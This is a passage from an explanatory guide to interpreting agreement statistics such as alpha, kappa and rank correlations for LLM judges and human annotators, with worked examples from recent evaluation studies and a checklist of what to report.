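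The item-by-item comparison can also mislead when ratings are imbalanced. On SummEval, Mistral's ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with human ratings, the lowest of the six LLMs, but Mistral did at least as well as a person on 62 per cent of items, the highest share. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to imbalanced ratings, for which they propose a correction. A judge that nearly always gives the most common rating will usually be close to the human ratings, even if it can't tell a good summary from a bad one. Reporting a correlation beside the test would also reveal the problem.

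### Rankings of only a few systems

A rank correlation between two short rankings can take only a few values. The table assumes that there are no ties.

| Number of systems | Highest possible taus | Highest possible rhos | Chance that a random ranking matches exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 0.33 | 1, 0.5 | 1 in 6 |
| 4 | 1, 0.67 | 1, 0.8 | 1 in 24 |
| 5 | 1, 0.8 | 1, 0.9 | 1 in 120 |
| 9 | 1, 0.94, 0.89 | 1, 0.98, 0.97 | 1 in 362,880 |

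With three systems, the sum of squared rank differences can only be 0, 2, 6 or 8, so rho can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. A random ranking has a 1 in 6 chance of a rho of 1 and a 1 in 2 chance of a rho of at least 0.5.

Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, compared human and automatic scores for three LLMs translating into two West African languages. They report a "perfect" rho of 1 for Fongbe and a "weak" rho of 0.5 for Hausa, and conclude that the reliability of automatic metrics varies dramatically between the languages. But the whole difference is one swap of neighbouring systems. On Hausa, the human raters put GPT-4o Mini first, while the automatic metrics put Claude Sonnet 4 first. Adjovi and colleagues do warn that such values only indicate whether the rankings match and aren't evidence of a strong statistical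 relationship. (They also list 0 as a possible value, which requires a tie.)

Their own data show how easily one swap can happen. On 2,500 Hausa sentences, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores slightly higher than GPT-4o Mini (38.50 to 38.37) on chrF++, a metric based on matching sequences of characters and words. On 10,000 sentences, GPT-4o Mini scores higher (39.08 to 36.14). Claude is first both times. The rho between these two rankings of the three systems is 0.5, the same as between the human and automatic rankings, even though both rankings here come from chrF++.

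More sentences would make each ranking more stable, but rho would still have only four possible values. With so few systems, it is more useful to print both rankings and the score differences, with an interval for each difference computed by resampling the sentences. Resampling the three systems would make little sense, since many of the new samples would contain the same system two or three times.

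## What high agreement between annotators does not show

Suppose annotators label a set of chatbot answers and alpha is 0.89. An evaluator who concludes that the labels can be trusted is relying on four further premises:

1. The annotators worked independently.
2. The items they labelled represent the data the evaluator will use.
3. The disagreement that remains is random.
4. The annotators agree about the thing the evaluator wanted to measure.

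Alpha can't establish any of these because it depends only on how the labels differ from one another. They would remain open even with a sample large enough to make sampling error negligible.

### Annotators who make the same mistakes

A mistake lowers alpha only if it makes annotators disagree. Suppose two LLM judges label 1,000 answers, half of which are harmful. Both mislabel the same 120 answers. The first judge also mislabels 27 that the second gets right, and the second mislabels 28 that the first gets right. They disagree on only these 55 answers, so alpha is 0.89, but each judge is wrong about 15 per cent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, the same alpha would imply an error rate of about 3 per cent.

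Annotators aren't rating independently if they discuss items or see one another's ratings. *Rating Roulette* notes that the experts who rated summaries for the SummEval benchmark had a kappa of 0.41 in their first round and 0.71 in their second. In the second round they could see the first-round scores, so 0.71 doesn't show how well new experts working alone would agree.

LLM judges may agree even when they rate items separately, because they learn from much the same text. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges*, ordinal alpha reached 0.87 between two LLM judges, but no judge's alpha with the human ratings was above 0.60.

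*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared nine LLMs with people on 70 social-media comments, each rated by more than 200 people. Both groups answered ten questions about each comment, such as how respectful it was and whether it was hate speech. The table shows five of the questions. The last column is the average quadratic kappa between an LLM and the median human answer.

| Question | Ordinal alpha, people | Ordinal alpha, LLMs | Kappa, LLM with people |
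|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | 0.810 | 0.874 | 0.920 |
| Violence | 0.697 | 0.758 | 0.872 |
| Genocide | 0.640 | 0.547 | 0.791 |
| Humiliation | 0.635 | 0.820 | 0.764 |
| Hate speech | 0.662 | 0.861 | 0.700 |

The LLMs agreed with one another more than people did on every question except genocide. On hate speech, their alpha was the second highest of the ten, but their agreement with people was the lowest. (The hate-speech question had three possible answers and the others had five, so the kappas are only roughly comparable.)

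To find out how the groups differed, Sachdeva and Boudol used a Rasch model, which splits each rating into separate parts:

log-odds of an answer over the next milder one = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the annotator − threshold for that answer

A question is "difficult" if only extreme comments get a high rating on it, and an annotator is "severe" if they are reluctant to give high ratings. When the researchers fixed the comments and questions at values estimated from human ratings, all nine LLMs were less severe than the median person, meaning they flagged comments more readily. A tendency that all nine share doesn't lower the alpha between them.

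The LLMs were especially likely to call a comment hate speech, but mostly less likely than expected to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. One comment described violence against disabled people. About 88 per cent of both people and LLMs found it violent, but 75 per cent of people said it called for genocide, compared with only one of the nine LLMs. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that LLMs take the severe questions literally but apply the hate-speech label to almost any negative language near a mention of an identity group, perhaps because of safety training. The genocide question asked about "deliberate killing of a large group", and the LLMs may have followed this wording more closely than people did, so a difference between the groups does not always mean that the LLMs are wrong.

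A scale built only from LLM ratings put 5,990 comments in nearly the same order as the human scale (rho 0.916). But using LLMs to estimate how much hate speech a website contains would probably give a figure that is too high by human standards.

### A panel of five LLM judges

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* scores 49 models on emotional support. It argues that people agree too little about such conversations to provide a standard, so it replaces human validation with three "certificates" of trust that need no human ratings. One is that LLM judges from five companies agree with one another, with an ordinal alpha of 0.91.

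The 0.91 probably describes averaged or pooled scores. On individual rating scales, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the main judge, had an average rho of only 0.565 with the other four. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average score of five judges who correlate at that level has a reliability of about 0.87, so the panel's figure doesn't apply to a single judge.

High agreement within the panel suggests that the scores don't depend much on which company's model assigns them, and that another panel of similar models would give similar results. But it can't show whether people in distress would feel supported. That requires a standard from outside the panel, such as users' own ratings or clinicians' judgement.

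The paper has a little evidence of this kind. Its judges scored real support conversations between two people, who had rated the experience themselves. The human comparisons cover 65 conversations, and the comparison between judges covers 74.

| Compared with Claude's scores | Rho |
|---|---|
| Scores from three other LLM judges | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Helper's rating of their own relevance | 0.40 |
| Seeker's rating of the helper's relevance | 0.30 |
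| Seeker's rating of the helper's empathy | 0.17 |
| Fall in the intensity of the seeker's emotion | 0.06 |

The judges agreed with one another far more than with the people seeking help. With 65 conversations, the last two correlations can't be distinguished from zero.

The paper responds that people's ratings of such conversations correlate with one another at only about 0.45. This is a fair point about the 0.40, because even a perfect judge would then correlate with one person's ratings at only about √0.45, or 0.67. The participants' ratings also cluster near the top of the scale, which lowers correlations further. But 0.17 is far below 0.67, and the paper acknowledges that it still needs a trial in which people apply the same scoring rules.

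Adding more judges doesn't remove mistakes that most of them share. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three LLMs assessed replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their majority vote had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, no better than Gemini alone at 0.75. Human raters can also miss the same things. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional-support replies, a majority vote of lay raters caught only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two experts had both marked.

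### A judge that agrees with itself

Evaluators sometimes run one LLM judge several times and compute alpha across the runs. This alpha measures the judge's repeatability, not agreement between independent annotators.

*Rating Roulette* ran three open-weight judges three times each with the same prompts and settings. On one task, the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its source. The table shows alpha across the runs and accuracy against human labels, averaged over the two labels. The last column shows results with sampling, the random choice among likely words, turned off, so each judge always gave the same answer.

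| Judge | Alpha across runs | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Low repeatability is a problem because a judge whose verdicts change between runs can't agree closely with anyone else. On MT-Bench, where judges chose the better of two chatbot conversations or called a tie, even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61 per cent of the time.

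A judge can become perfectly repeatable without becoming more accurate. Turning off sampling raises Llama's alpha across runs from 0.33 to 1, while its accuracy stays about the same. *Rating Roulette* concludes that this setting hurts accuracy, but the drops of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the usual variation between runs. A majority vote has a clearer effect, raising accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

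*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found judges that were both highly repeatable and strongly biased. The study tested 21 LLM judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. It measured position bias by showing each pair of answers in both orders and calculating how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from one half.

| Judge | Repeatability | Position bias |
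|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 |

A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless. Qwen 3 8B is not that extreme, but if it declared no ties, the order of the answers alone must have decided at least 38 per cent of the pairs. Ties could account for part of the measured bias, because neither answer wins a tied comparison. Norman and colleagues used a temperature of 0, which nearly eliminates random sampling, so the high repeatability is unsurprising.

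Changing something that shouldn't matter, such as question order, tests stability better than repeating the same prompt, which would not reveal order effects. Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of their ten questions and found a significant effect on four of the nine LLMs. The odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose a more hateful answer over the next milder one fell by almost half.

### Items that flatter or hide the annotators

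Alpha measures agreement on the items in the sample, so an evaluator can raise alpha by removing the difficult ones. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had pairs of graduate students rate chatbot replies for quality from 1 to 5. Removing the replies on which the two ratings differed by three or four points, a tenth of the total, raised quadratic kappa from 0.48 to 0.70. The paper describes the remaining data as high quality.

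Removing the replies that the students disagreed about may be a sensible way to clean training data, but it makes the 0.70 circular as a measure of reliability, because the researchers then measured agreement only on the remaining replies. New replies will include difficult ones, and nobody can identify those by disagreement until they have been rated.

Even a representative sample can contain too few of the items that matter most. In the study of 49 models, the standard deviation of the five judges' scores averaged 1.15 points when Claude gave at least 8 out of 10, and 2.32 when it gave less than 4. Only 62 of 2,673 scores were below 4, so an overall figure mostly reflects agreement about good replies. The difference is probably exaggerated, because selecting Claude's lowest scores also selects cases where Claude was unusually harsh. Even so, an evaluator looking for bad replies should compute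 agreement on a larger set of them.

Some reliability statistics describe the items more than the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built short science answers for which the correct marks were known, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark them against ten-point checklists. The judge got 4.7 per cent of its verdicts wrong, nearly always by accepting a point that the answer hadn't made. Zhu then computed three statistics from the judge's verdicts and from the correct ones:

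- KR-20, a version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no data, measures whether the points on a checklist tend to rank the answers alike.
- The dependability index measures how far scores are from a pass mark relative to the error in them.
- Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often a pass or fail would match the result on all the points that the checklist could have included.

The last two depend on the pass mark, which is five points in this table.

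| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Share of pass-or-fail decisions that were correct | 0.928 | 1 |

A perfect judge would not do meaningfully better than Claude on the first statistic and would do worse on the next two. In simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.7 per cent, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when the answers were about equally good to 0.68 when their quality varied widely.

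All the data come from one judge with one prompt, so the judge's errors can't be distinguished from differences between the answers. Krippendorff's alpha is better in this respect because it compares annotators, but it also rises when the items are more varied. Zhu suggests also computing any such statistic on correct labels, where they exist, to see what a perfect judge would get.

### Disagreement that follows a pattern

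Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta argued in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008) that the usual threshold of 0.8 is a poor guide for data used to train a model. Random mistakes may do little harm even when alpha is well below 0.8, because they contain no pattern for the model to learn. But if the disagreement follows a pattern, the model can learn that pattern along with the real ones, even when alpha is above 0.8.

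In an invented example, annotators A and B label 10,000 answers, half of them harmful, and a developer trains a model on B's labels. In one case, each annotator mislabels 15 per cent of the answers at random. In the other, A is always right and B makes only one kind of mistake, labelling 400 sarcastic harmful answers as harmless.

| B's mistakes | Alpha | Model's score on B's labels | Model's true accuracy |
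|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of answers, at random | 0.49 | 85% | close to 100% |
| All sarcastic harmful answers | 0.92 | 100% | 96% |

In the first row, B labels most answers of each kind correctly, so a model with enough examples learns the right label for each kind. It scores only 85 per cent on B's labels because the other 15 per cent of those labels are wrong. In the second row, the model learns to label sarcastic answers as harmless. B's test labels contain the same mistake, so the model gets a perfect score while missing every sarcastic harmful answer.

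Reidsma and Carletta therefore recommend looking for patterns in the disagreements instead of relying on a threshold. The pattern in the second row would be easy to find, since all 400 disputed answers are sarcastic and B always gives the milder label. Random mistakes still matter, because a model needs more examples to learn despite them.

Comparing annotators can't reveal a pattern they all share. Sachdeva and Boudol found that all nine LLMs flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity would predict, while they mostly flagged comments about gay people less readily. A classifier trained on such labels could learn to treat the two groups differently, and a high alpha between the LLMs would not show this.

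### Agreement about the wrong thing

To find out whether a judge measures what it should, an evaluator has to compare it with an outside standard. The result depends on the standard as well as the judge.

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench. The judges chose the same answer as human experts 79 to 85 per cent of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51, and each judge's percentage was 34 to 41 points above its kappa. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three possible verdicts (the first answer, the second or a tie). But with chance agreement at one third, 85 per cent agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 0.78, not the 0.48 they report.

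Ties probably explain the rest. The percentages leave out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa seems to include them. Suppose a judge never declares a tie and matches people on 85 per cent of the other comparisons. If the two remaining verdicts are equally common, kappa is 0.70. If people also called 19 per cent of all comparisons ties, including those comparisons lowers kappa to 0.48. More than half of the gap could therefore come from ties. The advice to report a chance-corrected figure still holds, but it and the percentage should cover the same comparisons.

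A kappa of 0.48 may also be about as high as this standard allows. *Rating Roulette* found that people agreed with one another 83 per cent of the time, with an alpha of 0.48, on the MT-Bench comparisons that at least two people had judged.

MT-Bench measures whether a judge shares people's preferences, which is a different ability from spotting wrong answers. The judges did very differently on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.875 there, compared with 0.489 on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, with a kappa of 0.283. Its MT-Bench rank means little because the kappas there are so close together, but its low kappa on JudgeBench matters to anyone who wants a judge to spot wrong answers.

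A high overall figure can similarly hide low agreement on individual criteria. In the study of replies to users showing signs of psychosis, the majority vote's kappa of 0.74 combined several criteria. Kappa was 0.97 for whether a reply failed to refer the user to help, but 0.34 for whether it embellished what the user had said.

Annotators can agree well while using a scale that doesn't work. In a working scale, moving an annotator from "agree" to "strongly agree" takes a more hateful comment than moving one from "neither" to "agree". On the violence question, the nine LLMs had an ordinal alpha of 0.758, but their thresholds in the Rasch model were not in this order, which suggests that some middle answers were hardly ever the most likely choice. Ordinal alpha is poorly suited to detecting this because an unused category doesn't change it. Merging a few answers may fix the scale.

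### When disagreement is information

Some researchers do not regard disagreement on subjective questions as error. Dsouza and Kovatchev cite Elisa Leonardelli and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that disagreement is intrinsic to judging offensive language and opposed forcing annotators to agree. They also cite Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues, who warned in 2023 that pooling preferences to train a model favours the majority and can ignore minority views.

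One comment in the hate-speech study told an immigrant to learn the language. About 65 per cent of people found it dehumanising and 35 per cent did not. A single majority label would hide this division, which a moderator might want to know about. For questions like this, a very high alpha may just mean that the annotators were too alike.

High agreement does not show that annotators read the instructions correctly. One scale in the five-judge panel rated the severity of contradictions in a model's replies. Claude gave 222 conversations a score of 8 or more out of 10, and GPT-5.4 gave 218 of them a score below 3, apparently because the instructions did not make clear whether 10 meant many contradictions or none. If both judges had read the scale backwards, alpha could have been high even though every score was wrong. Disagreement caused by unclear instructions is usually taken to show only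 that the instructions need work, and clearer definitions can help a lot, as they did for the doctoral students who labelled political science texts.

Dsouza and Kovatchev tested how much disagreement depends on the task. They had the same students rate replies one at a time and choose between two replies to the same prompt, deliberately giving them only general instructions to judge "quality". Agreement was similar in the two formats (kappa was 0.48 and 0.43), but the students disagreed about different replies. The correlation between disagreement in the two formats was only 0.2, and Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the task than on the replies.

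This claim is probably too strong. Only two students judged each reply, so a single careless rating could make an easy reply look ambiguous in one format but not the other. That would keep the correlation low even if some replies really were more ambiguous than others. The study does show that ratings from two annotators are too few to label a particular reply "ambiguous".

Evaluators can often tell whether disagreement comes from opinion or confusion by collecting a little more data. If annotators give the same answers a few weeks later, their disagreement is more likely to reflect stable views. If the disagreement shrinks when the instructions are rewritten, confusion was part of the cause. Comparing groups also helps. In the SummEval ratings, alpha was 0.48 to 0.51 among crowd workers but never exceeded 0.25 between crowd workers and experts. The two groups seem to have applied different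 standards, so an average of all their ratings would not represent either group.

### What to report beside the coefficient

A reader who sees only "alpha = 0.89" can't check any of the four premises. The following details make that possible.

| What to report | What it helps a reader judge |
|---|---|
| Who the annotators were and whether they conferred, or which LLMs, prompts and settings were used | Whether they could have shared mistakes |
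| How the items were chosen, which were dropped, and how often each rating occurred | Whether the agreement would carry over to new data |
| Disagreements counted by type of item and by direction | Whether the remaining disagreement is random |
| Misses and false alarms against an outside standard, with agreement among people on the same items | Whether the labels measure the right thing, and how well any annotator could do |
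| For an LLM judge, results from repeated runs and from changes that shouldn't matter, such as the order of answers | Whether a repeatable judge is also biased |
| A separate figure for each question or criterion | Whether a good average hides a weak part |
| Each annotator's individual labels | Whether a majority label hides a real division of opinion |

Norman and colleagues recommend running LLM judges at least three times, presenting every pair in both orders, and using at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.

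Counting misses and false alarms takes the most work, because someone has to establish the correct labels, but it also shows what to fix. In Zhu's study, five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so a team could start by rewriting those five.
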